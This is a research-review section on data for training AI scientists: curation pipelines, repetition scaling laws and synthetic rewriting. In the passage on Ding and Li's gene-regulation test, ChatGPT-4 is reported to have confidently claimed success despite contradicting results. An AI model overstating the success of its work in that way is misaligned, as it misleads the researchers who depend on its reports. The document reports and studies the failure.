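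Failed experiments can be useful training data when someone has kept the records. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on a laboratory's past attempts to make new crystals, including unpublished failures. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that chemists chose, according to Ding (2026) in *Scaling Science*. Measuring how much the failures contributed would require comparing the model with one trained without them.

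Records that seem useless can later become useful. Ding describes how Kozlov and colleagues searched about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records, which are measurements used to identify molecules, for reactions that everyone had missed. They needed newer methods based on machine learning to find these reactions, and they confirmed some of them in new experiments.

### Whether models learn when to give up a hypothesis

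Papers present research as a linear story, so they rarely show how researchers came to drop an explanation that failed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that a literature filtered for success cannot teach a model how and when to abandon a hypothesis. It gives the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the theory of the time ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it later won him a Nobel Prize. The paper argues that a statistical model would probably have discarded the measurement.

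The paper's direct evidence is a test by Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*. They asked ChatGPT-4 to work out how three genes, called P, I and O, control whether a bacterium makes an enzyme that digests lactose. The model designed experiments, and a researcher ran them in a simulated laboratory and reported the results. In the simulation, I and O both block production, one chemically and one physically, and P does nothing, whereas in the standard account of these bacteria P helps to switch production on.

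ChatGPT-4 proposed five hypotheses and then 12 experiments all at once. The results contradicted one hypothesis, which gave P its textbook role, but ChatGPT-4 did not change it or propose another experiment, and confidently reported success. It scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and got the same score in a repeat the next day. People who did the same task in a 1997 study considered about 14 hypotheses each and scored 1.67 on average.

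This is weak evidence for a general claim about training data. Ding and Li tested one model, twice, in April 2024, and the human participants did not do well either. The model may also have failed because it had learned the textbook too well, rather than because its training data lacked accounts of failures. Distinguishing these explanations would require training one model with records of abandoned hypotheses and another without them.

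A much larger study found the same behaviour in later models. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas of science, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120b. A separate analysis labelled each step of the agents' reasoning as, for example, stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief after contrary evidence. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the labelling, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

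Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to supply what the agents lacked by giving them part of the record of an earlier successful attempt before they began a new one. On routine tasks such as building a prediction model, one or two steps from the record improved the result. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, only a nearly complete record helped, and it left little of the problem to solve. They concluded that developers would have to train models on the reasoning itself. If so, records of scientists changing their minds would be valuable, but published papers contain few of them.

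Research from the second half of 2026 suggests that models understand contrary evidence but often fail to act on it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) presented models with results for or against a hypothesis, such as a drug raising or lowering a gene's activity. On average, every model became more confident after supporting results and less confident after refuting ones. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on biological data after removing the evidence for the correct answer. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing, but they gave the original answer so often that Claude-based agents still received 77% of the available credit. Agents often kept their answers even when the evidence was reversed.

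Clear instructions may overcome part of this. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with only a planning step never stated a belief and then updated it. It did so when a fixed procedure required it to record its confidence in each hypothesis and cite evidence for every change. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol on data with a narrow peak hidden in an unmeasured range. The models found the right equation when they took measurements in that range early and hit a clear anomaly. This is evidence against the claim that a model trained on published successes cannot respond to a surprise. The models had more trouble deciding to look where no existing hypothesis predicted anything unusual.

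### What can be worked out without a written record

Some of what papers omit is tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners use but do not write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people cannot put all of it into words. An experienced researcher may see at once that a curve has the wrong shape but be unable to explain how they can tell. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* relies on this argument when it claims that training on more of the same literature cannot recover tacit knowledge or knowledge of failures.

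One reply is that published papers can together imply findings that none of them states. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson found an example in 1986. Some papers linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected fish oil with the syndrome, so Swanson got a new hypothesis by combining the two groups. A model trained on the whole literature is well placed to find more such links. But this method draws its conclusions from published facts, so it doesn't recover know-how that was never written down.

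*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can work out the unwritten decisions too. Its system, PaperRepro, reads a machine learning paper and tries to write a program that gives the same results. Such papers routinely leave out details the program needs, such as how to prepare the data or how fast the model should learn.

The study borrows three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work. PaperRepro looks for it in the code of papers that the target paper cites. Somatic knowledge comes from a practitioner's own experience. PaperRepro substitutes for it by running the program, studying the errors and scores, and revising. Collective knowledge consists of a research community's habits. To find these, PaperRepro reproduces groups of similar papers and notes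 which tricks keep working. The somatic category fits poorly, since Collins meant bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, and debugging a program involves no such skill.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and networks. They measured the gap between the new program's score and the score of the original authors' program, as a percentage of the higher score. If the original authors' program scores 0.80 and the new one 0.72, the gap is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. A program that fails to run has a gap of 100%.

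PaperRepro's average gap was 10%, compared with 35% for the best earlier system and about 80% for a general-purpose agent using the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without analysing how to reuse code from cited papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
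| Without habits learned from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the program mattered most, but code from related papers was important too. In the first drafts for these two fields, more than 70% of the code came from other papers' programs, either directly or with changes. In one case, PaperRepro had to decide how to link similar products in a recommendation program. One cited paper's code built the links once, and another's changed them during training. PaperRepro chose the first method, which was also the one used in the target paper.

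So extra text can fill at least some of the gaps in this kind of research, where code is public and a test run takes few resources. Human experts also rated PaperRepro's programs as more faithful to the papers than its best rival's, 8.5 out of 10 against 6.2, so it was not merely reaching similar scores by other methods.

The study has two limits that matter for the rest of science. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit only if their agent can recover it when given all the code and test results, so the definition excludes knowledge the agent still can't recover. PaperRepro could also compare its results with the paper's and revise until they nearly matched, which a researcher attempting something new can't do because there is no published score to aim for.

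The battery group from earlier in this report could recover some missing details in a similar way. If a paper leaves out a heating time, the group can look at related recipes or try several durations and measure the results. If a recipe produces an unwanted by-product that the paper doesn't mention, the group will find it on the first attempt. Each trial may take days or weeks instead of minutes, though automated laboratories could shorten that. A competitor can also rediscover a manufacturer's secret settings by paying for the experiments again.

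Other omissions can't be filled in by experiment. If another group dropped a family of compounds three years ago, new experiments may lead to the same dead end, but they can't show whether that group saw poor conductivity, ran out of money or lost interest. Even access to the original data doesn't always settle such questions, and it didn't in eleven of the thirteen cases where AI agents tried to retrace astrophysics papers. Physical skill is also hard to recover. A program can infer from several papers that the pellet must be pressed evenly, but someone still has to learn how an even press feels, or build a machine that can do it. King lists this tacit experimental understanding among the areas where human scientists remain ahead.

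The judgement of what to work on is probably the hardest to reconstruct. A published paper describes the experiment its authors chose, but rarely the ones they rejected or why. Rerunning the chosen experiment can't recover that information. The only ways to get it are to ask the people involved or to record their decisions as they make them.

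## Cleaning and selecting data with AI

Curation is the work of extracting, cleaning and choosing data before training. Scanned documents, such as old theses, have to be converted into text, and readable documents are often mixed with copies, advertisements and spam. Curation now relies heavily on AI models, which can read pages that older software garbled and grade far more text than people could.

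### From a PDF to training text

Suppose a rival of the battery group posted a paper on a solid electrolyte as a PDF, with two columns, several equations and a table of conductivities. A PDF usually stores individual characters and their positions on the page, because the format began as a way to describe printed pages. Simple software may read straight across both columns and turn the table into a string of numbers with no rows or columns.

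In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) transcribed pages with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Their software gives the model a picture of each page along with some of the characters and their coordinates from the file. Given only the picture, the model tended to complete unfinished sentences or invent text where the image was unclear. They trained the model, which has 7 billion parameters, cheaply by using about 260,000 pages transcribed by a larger model, GPT-4o. It converts a million pages for about $190, compared with more than $6,200 for GPT-4o.

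*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) improved the model with reinforcement learning. It used artificial pages whose correct text was known, so automatic tests could score each attempt. The largest gains were on formulas, tables and pages with several columns, all of which the electrolyte paper has.

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used the first version of this software to prepare data for Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawl that began with academic sites, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls.

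| Step | PDFs remaining |
|---|---|
| Crawling | 238 million |
| Language and spam checks, text extraction | 160 million |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 156 million |
| Removal of personal data | 148 million |
| Simple quality rules | 108 million |

Comparing every pair among 160 million documents would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons, so the team used a shortcut called MinHash to find near-duplicates. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words. The similarity of two documents, J, is the number of runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs in both. A preprint and its published version might share 900 of 1,000 distinct runs, so J = 0.9. MinHash assigns every run a pseudo-random number and keeps the lowest for each document. Two documents have the same lowest number with probability J.

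The software repeats this with many different numberings and sorts the results into groups. It flags two documents as possible duplicates only if they agree on every number in at least one group. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used 26 groups of 11 numbers, so the chance of flagging a pair is 1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶, which is 90% when J = 0.8 but only 1.3% when J = 0.5. Duplicates were rare among the PDFs, but two thirds of the web pages that had passed the basic filters were exact copies of others.

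Whether to remove personal data depends on the type of document. An author's name and employer belong on a conference paper, but a model should not learn the same details from a bank statement. One model therefore checked each document's first page for sensitive details, a smaller one identified the type of document, and fixed rules determined which combinations of the two to remove. The last step removed 40 million documents, including any that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers.

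The finished collection has 972 billion tokens in about 101 million documents. The main stage of training used 805 billion of these tokens, which made up 13.6% of the text in that stage. The collection is 14 times the size of SciLaD, Foppiano and colleagues' set of free papers, but much of the larger collection is not research. Poznanski and colleagues classed 60% of a sample of pages from a similar crawl as academic, and the rest included brochures, legal documents and slides.

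They also measured how much a model gains from more accurate text extraction. They took a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on 50 billion tokens from academic PDFs. One copy trained on text extracted by older software, and another on text that olmOCR extracted from the same PDFs. The average score on six tests was 53.9 with the older software and 55.2 with olmOCR. Most of the gain came from a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday description. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects including physics and chemistry, stayed at 61.1. Because both copies trained on the same papers, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding papers to a training set that had none, which might be larger.

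### FinePDFs and the problem with counting documents

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) is a larger collection, with about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, built it from the PDFs in Common Crawl after nearly exhausting the archive's web pages. Running a vision-language model on all 1.29 billion files would have cost too much, so a small program first predicted which files needed it, mainly scans. Ordinary software extracted the text from the rest.

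The vision-language model invented fluent paragraphs on about one page in a thousand, usually a blank page or a picture. Hugging Face could find these paragraphs because they always began the same way. A wrong digit in a table of conductivities would be much harder to catch. The PDF Association, an industry body, complained that Hugging Face had overlooked the tags, metadata and embedded files in some PDFs, which could provide more of a document's meaning.

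Even 3 trillion tokens would hardly change when text runs out. PDFs matter more for the kind of text they contain than for the amount. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, describes processing tens of millions of PDFs because specialist writing in fields such as science, medicine and law is scarce on web pages.

Document counts can be a poor guide to how much text such collections gain or lose. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that 3% of the documents with any text held half of all the text. Files of three pages or fewer made up 46% of the documents but held only 6% of the text. Common Crawl used to cut files off at one megabyte, which affected 23% of these documents but 63% of their text. Standard software recovered at most 11% of the text in the cut files.

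Hugging Face tried to download the cut files again and recovered about half of them, but those could contain much more or less than half of the text. Similarly, Olmo 3's developers kept 45% of the PDFs they crawled, but that figure doesn't show what share of the text they kept. Both figures count a 300-page thesis full of measurements as one document, the same as a one-page flyer.

### How a small model learns to grade text

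After extraction, developers decide which documents are worth training on. Usually, a large model rates a small sample, and a much smaller model learns to predict the ratings. This method became popular in 2024, after *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) used it to select educational web pages.

To build *FinePDFs-Edu*, Hugging Face used a model with 235 billion parameters to rate about 300,000 extracts for educational value, from 0 to 5. It then trained a small language model to predict those ratings. On one high-end chip, the small model could rate more than 220 extracts a second, compared with about 14 for the large one. Requiring a rating of at least 3 would have kept only 2% of the documents, so the company kept the top 10% in each language by predicted rating, more than 350 billion tokens in all.

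Ettinger and colleagues had 9.7 billion web pages to grade. At these speeds, a single chip would need 22 years with the large model and about 17 months with the small one. They used fastText, a program that needs even less computing and predicts a grade from a document's words and short phrases. In a comparison in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), fastText graded 100 billion tokens in half an hour, while a small language model took 21.5 hours.

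The training examples determine what such a program treats as high quality. Ettinger and colleagues used mostly chatbot conversations and instructions paired with answers as good examples, along with posts from a forum where people explain things simply. They used ordinary web pages as bad examples. The program therefore favours text that resembles a helpful reply, and a laboratory report may not resemble one.

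### Choosing the mix of subjects

Developers also have to decide how much of each subject to include. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, each with 20 levels of quality. They trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixes of topics and measured each model's loss on correct answers to test questions.

The team used these results to fit formulas that predicted the loss for any mix, then used software to search for the mix with the lowest predicted average loss. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software in the web text. Within each topic, they dropped the worst 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

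Compared with leaving the subjects in their natural proportions, the mix reduced the loss on correct answers in models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss, in bits per byte of text, fell from 0.719 to 0.617 for mathematics and from 0.592 to 0.489 for code, but only from 1.017 to 0.995 for general questions.

### What selection is worth

A fair test of cleaning trains the same model on the same number of tokens each time, so that only the choice of text differs. Gowtham and colleagues at the company BluBridge did this with 530-million-parameter models and 10.6 billion tokens of web text. The scores are averages over a set of standard tests.

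| Cleaning applied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text extraction only | 41.23 |
| Adding simple filters | 42.43 |
| Adding removal of duplicates | 45.45 |
| Adding quality classifiers | 48.22 |

They also compared their method with DataComp-LM, a leading method from 2024, using models with 3 billion parameters. Their model reached the same score with 34.4% less compute. But they had trained one of the two classifiers to find text similar to practice questions from the tests used for scoring, so some of the gain may come from preparing the model for those tests. The models were also weak (the best scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%), so the comparison is weak evidence about advanced science.

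In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from better selection, and the improvement over DataComp-LM fits that forecast. Using 34.4% less compute is equivalent to having 1.5 times as much, an increase developers make in three or four months at recent growth rates. Cleaning as a whole brings a larger gain. It raised the small model's score by seven points, whereas the larger model scored only 1.4 points higher than one trained on DataComp-LM's already selected text.

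Such gains add up over the years, and researchers may have credited some of them to better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by how well models predict two fixed collections of text. Training on better web pages might help a model answer questions without making it much better at predicting those texts.

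*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. The transformer dates from 2017, so that switch can't explain why models kept improving afterwards. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay based on experience in the field, argues that better data has mattered far more than most technical changes in recent years. It counts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a real advance in algorithms, but one that also depends on good datasets.

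A more direct test is to vary the data and the model design separately. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and found that data accounted for most of the progress. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the result might differ at full scale. In *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Epoch AI also considers it possible that better data explains most of the reduction in the compute needed for a given ability. Data has probably been a large part of recent progress, but there is no reliable figure for its share in the leading models.

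### Building scientific datasets

AI systems can also build datasets for particular kinds of research. AutoSDT, presented in 2025 by a team led by researchers at Ohio State University, searches public code for programs that analyse scientific data and turns each one into a task with instructions and a working solution. It produced 5,404 tasks in four disciplines. Experts checked 256 of them and judged 93% of the tasks realistic and 92% of the solutions correct. Training on the tasks doubled a model's success rate on a test of scientific data analysis, but only to 7.8%. The method depends on public code, so it can't build datasets for laboratory experiments.

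Other systems turn papers into tables. In 2024, Maciej Polak and Dane Morgan described ChatExtract, which uses a language model to find sentences that report a material's properties and extract the values. The model then answers follow-up questions designed to expose mistakes. In a test on bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression, the system found about 88% of the values in the text, and about 91% of the values it extracted were correct.

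Errors add up when a record has many parts. If a recipe has six details and the software gets each one right 90% of the time, only 53% of the recipes will be entirely correct, assuming the errors are independent. Even perfect extraction would copy a misleading conductivity value from the paper into the table.

### Joining an organisation's records

Companies hold much of the engineering knowledge that isn't public, but rarely keep it in one place. A battery factory might have handwritten work orders, scanned inspection forms and sensor readings stored inside each machine. Vision-language models make the scans easier to read. Combining the records is harder, because the same word, number or code can mean different things in different departments.

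If two columns in a furnace log are identical, the software may have recorded one sensor twice, in which case an engineer can delete a column. Or two sensors may have given the same readings that day because a setting that normally makes them differ was off. The log doesn't show which happened, so someone has to ask an operator or inspect the furnace. A language model can reformat the dates and suggest which columns to check, but it can't determine whether a column is a duplicate without the same information.

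Getting permission to use data can take even longer than cleaning it. Chip manufacturers, for example, worry about industrial espionage and may keep factory computers off the internet. Departments may have conflicting security rules or fear that the data will make them look bad. Each separate source adds more negotiation and cleaning, so a small archive from ten departments can take more work than a huge one from a single machine.

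This may be less of an obstacle for an AI system that works inside the company. The company could give it the same access it gives a new employee, and many large companies are already combining their records for other reasons. AI can also write much of the conversion software. But a developer who wants to train one model on the records of a hundred competing manufacturers would still need an agreement with each one.

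### Missing information and discarded expertise

Neither cleaning a paper nor rewriting it with a model can supply information that nobody recorded. Better extraction may recover every digit in the electrolyte paper's table, but it won't reveal why the group left out three pellets. A model could fill in a missing heating time with a plausible guess, but if the guess enters the dataset unmarked, later models will learn from it as if it were a measurement. Selection also can't raise the standard of the data above that of the best work on record.

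Cleaning can also remove written expertise. Under the grading instructions for FinePDFs-Edu, text rated higher if it was suitable for teaching schoolchildren, and only text without complex content could get the highest rating. An excellent paper on ion transport would therefore probably get a low rating. Hugging Face also tried instructions that favored expert analysis, but on its tests, selecting text this way was barely better than not filtering. The company suggested this might be because none of the tests measured graduate-level knowledge.

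Tables posed a similar problem. Removing every table gave the best scores, but only two of the tests required understanding tables, so the company chose to repair or remove only the faulty tables. An earlier filter for web pages removed many pages of computer code because of a rule about curly brackets. Developers who choose filters by their effect on general tests can discard material that researchers need without seeing scores drop.

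Some of this loss is avoidable. Where possible, Gowtham and colleagues removed bad lines instead of whole documents. This kept 16% more text than a standard set of document filters and gave better scores. Ettinger and colleagues added a separate collection of papers that preserved the original mathematical notation. Developers could also set quality thresholds for each technical field and test models on expert questions.

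Filtering needs the most care with rare subjects. A filter that keeps a tenth of all documents will still leave millions of pages on a common subject such as school algebra. But if only forty documents explain how to stop a particular ceramic from cracking, keeping a tenth at random would leave about four, and a filter that gives technical writing low scores might leave none.

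## Repeating and rewriting a limited stock of text

The simplest way to get more out of only forty documents on a rare subject is to train on them several times. A developer can also have a language model rewrite each one in new forms, such as a tutorial or a set of questions with answers. Both methods use extra compute to make up for missing data. Researchers have measured fairly well how much each method helps, though mostly with small models.

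### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of passes over the same text. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which their results put at about 94%. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much:

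D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The best fit was R* = 15.4.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and trains on them four times, so R = 3. Then R/R* is 0.195, and 1 − e^(−0.195) is 0.177. Multiplying by 15.4 gives 2.73, so D′ is 3.73 times U, or 373 billion tokens. Four passes are therefore almost as good as 400 billion fresh tokens. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times the original text, and forty passes are equivalent to 15.2 times. The limit is 16.4 times, however many passes the developer makes.

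In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues included a gain from repetition in their estimate of the effective stock because of results like this. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the text with computer code without lowering the model's scores on language tasks.

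### When repetition does harm

Under this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but never make the model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in their experiments and left the clearest cases out when they fitted the formula.

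*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model relative to the text (N/U). For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice was 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new one. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better. They also found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

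Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated tokens with fresh ones. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text at every training budget they tried. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. On the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, while one with 2 billion parameters did best after about four.

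This is a problem for a slow-growing stock such as scientific papers, because larger models may get fewer useful passes out of each paper. However, papers are only a small part of a large model's training data, and Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the data did about a quarter of the damage predicted by their formula for repeating all of it. They also trained without weight decay, which probably made repetition more harmful than it had to be.

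Repeating a small part of a dataset can do disproportionate damage. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They kept the 10% share fixed, so more repeats meant a smaller pool. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens, which made the model only as good as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute. A likely reason is that memorising a tiny pool uses little of a model's capacity and a large pool is almost as useful as fresh text, but a medium-sized pool takes up a lot of capacity.

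The number of repeats that did the most damage fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, to 155 for the largest. If the trend continued, it would be about six for a model with 10 billion parameters. For comparison, the developers of Olmo 3 repeated their best web pages up to seven times. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the trend to make exact predictions for very large models, and the trend is hard to reconcile with the finding that early repeats do almost no harm. Still, a developer who plans to repeat scientific papers more often than other text should test the effect on a model of realistic size.

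### Changing the text on each pass

One way to delay memorisation is to change the text slightly each time the model sees it, which researchers call training-time augmentation. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model of 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount. When the text was repeated unchanged, the loss on new text fell to a low of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose steadily.

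Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss to 3.841. The best combination reached 3.805 by using fewer random replacements, presenting half the texts in reverse order, and sometimes having the model predict a token several places ahead. A drop of 0.21 means the model typically gives the correct token about 23% more probability. Some changes did not help, such as moving a passage from the middle of a text to the end for the model to fill in. The experiment used one very small model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger ones.

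Diffusion language models have this kind of variation built in. During training, the software hides a random selection of tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides, whereas a standard model uses only the text that came before. The diffusion model therefore rarely gets the same exercise twice. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on 100 million tokens. The best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. They estimate that repeated text stays almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes in a diffusion model, compared with about four in a standard one.

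Later work explains most of this advantage. The standard models in that comparison used weak weight decay. When Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned the weight decay of a standard model with 257 million parameters in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, its loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42. The same change lowered the diffusion model's loss from 3.60 to 3.48, so the two became roughly equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, which developers can add to standard training. When Xu and colleagues combined this with strong weight decay, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

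Diffusion models also take more compute to train, 16 times as much as standard models by one widely quoted estimate, when both train on fresh text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and reduced the figure to 12.8 by scoring diffusion models in the order in which they fill in text. Newer designs that process text in short blocks needed 3 to 8 times as much compute as standard models.

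Prabhudesai and colleagues give a formula for the compute at which a diffusion model overtakes a standard one. Ten times as much unique text raises this threshold about 150-fold. For a trillion tokens, roughly the amount in all published papers, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 2,000 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This estimate is very uncertain because it applies the formula to 10,000 times more text than the largest dataset it was based on. But it suggests that diffusion is better suited to small specialist collections than to pretraining on the whole literature.

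### Rewriting text in new forms

A language model can vary a text much more than random changes can. Suppose the battery group's paper describes a pellet 0.1 cm thick, with an area of 0.8 cm² and a resistance of 250 ohms. A rewriting model could turn this into a question about the material's conductivity, followed by the calculation 0.1 / (250 × 0.8) = 0.0005 siemens per centimetre. It could also write a textbook passage on measuring conductivity or a dialogue between a student and a supervisor. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of rewriting, which starts from an existing document, from "textbook-style" synthetic data.

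The form of the rewrite matters a lot. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared twelve sets of rewriting instructions by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. They averaged each model's scores over 12 general tests. The model trained on the best collection of original web text scored 13.77.

| Form of rewrite | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
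|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem with worked solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Rewritten text worked better every time it was mixed with original text. Even then, models trained on summaries or encyclopaedia-style paraphrases scored lower than models trained on the best original web text alone. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality collection with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99, so developers might be able to use some of the text that their filters now discard.

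Larger rewriting models did not produce better training data. A model with one billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion, so rewriting takes relatively little computing. FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, took about 14,700 hours of computing time on high-end chips, equivalent to running a hundred of them for six days.

Variety seemed to matter more than correctness. One rewriting model, Qwen 3, included a problem and a solution every time, but many of its texts began in the same way. Another, SmolLM2, completed only 68% of its solutions, yet its output was better for training. General tests may understate the harm from such errors, since correct working is essential when a model is learning to calculate conductivities. Much of the gain came from reading comprehension and factual questions, while scores on some tests of everyday reasoning were lower than after training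 on original text. A model trained on questions and answers has practised the format of the tests, so part of its gain may not reflect better knowledge.

### How SynPro trains a rewriter

The rewriting models in that comparison followed fixed instructions. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, which trains the rewriter to produce what a particular model has not yet learned. The rewriter either rephrases a document in cleaner language or turns it into a new form, such as a comparison or a chain of reasoning.

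A small rewriter with a billion parameters first rewrites the original documents. A new model, the student, trains on the rewrites and the originals until its loss on a separate reference set stops falling. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriter to increase its reward, which depends on the student's current state. The improved rewriter processes the original documents again, and its output is added to the training set. The cycle repeats until the student stops improving, which took three rounds.

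The reward has three parts:

- **Quality.** A small language model grades the writing on criteria such as coherence and focus.
- **Faithfulness.** A rephrased document must keep the meaning and structure of the original and be no more than 1.25 times as long. For other forms, a second model judges whether the content agrees with the source.
- **Influence.** This part estimates how much a rewrite would help the student, and it counts three times as much as each of the others.

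SynPro estimates the influence of each rewrite by training a copy of the student on the reference set once and then measuring how much the copy's loss on that rewrite has fallen. A large fall means that the rewrite and the reference set teach similar things that the student has not yet learned. Training the student briefly on each rewrite and measuring its improvement on the reference set would be more direct, but would take too much computing.

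Yu and Xiong gave each student model a tenth as much text as the compute-optimal rule recommends. They compared SynPro with plain repetition and with a model trained on fresh text throughout. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests.

| Student model | Original tokens | Repetition | SynPro | Fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
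| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Matching SynPro's results with fresh text would take 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as matching the results of repetition. Without reinforcement learning, the same two kinds of rewrite reached a ratio of only 2.1. Removing the faithfulness reward also cut the ratio to 2.1, so invented content seems to do harm. On new documents, 96% of SynPro's reformatted texts agreed with their source, compared with 35% for the untrained rewriter.

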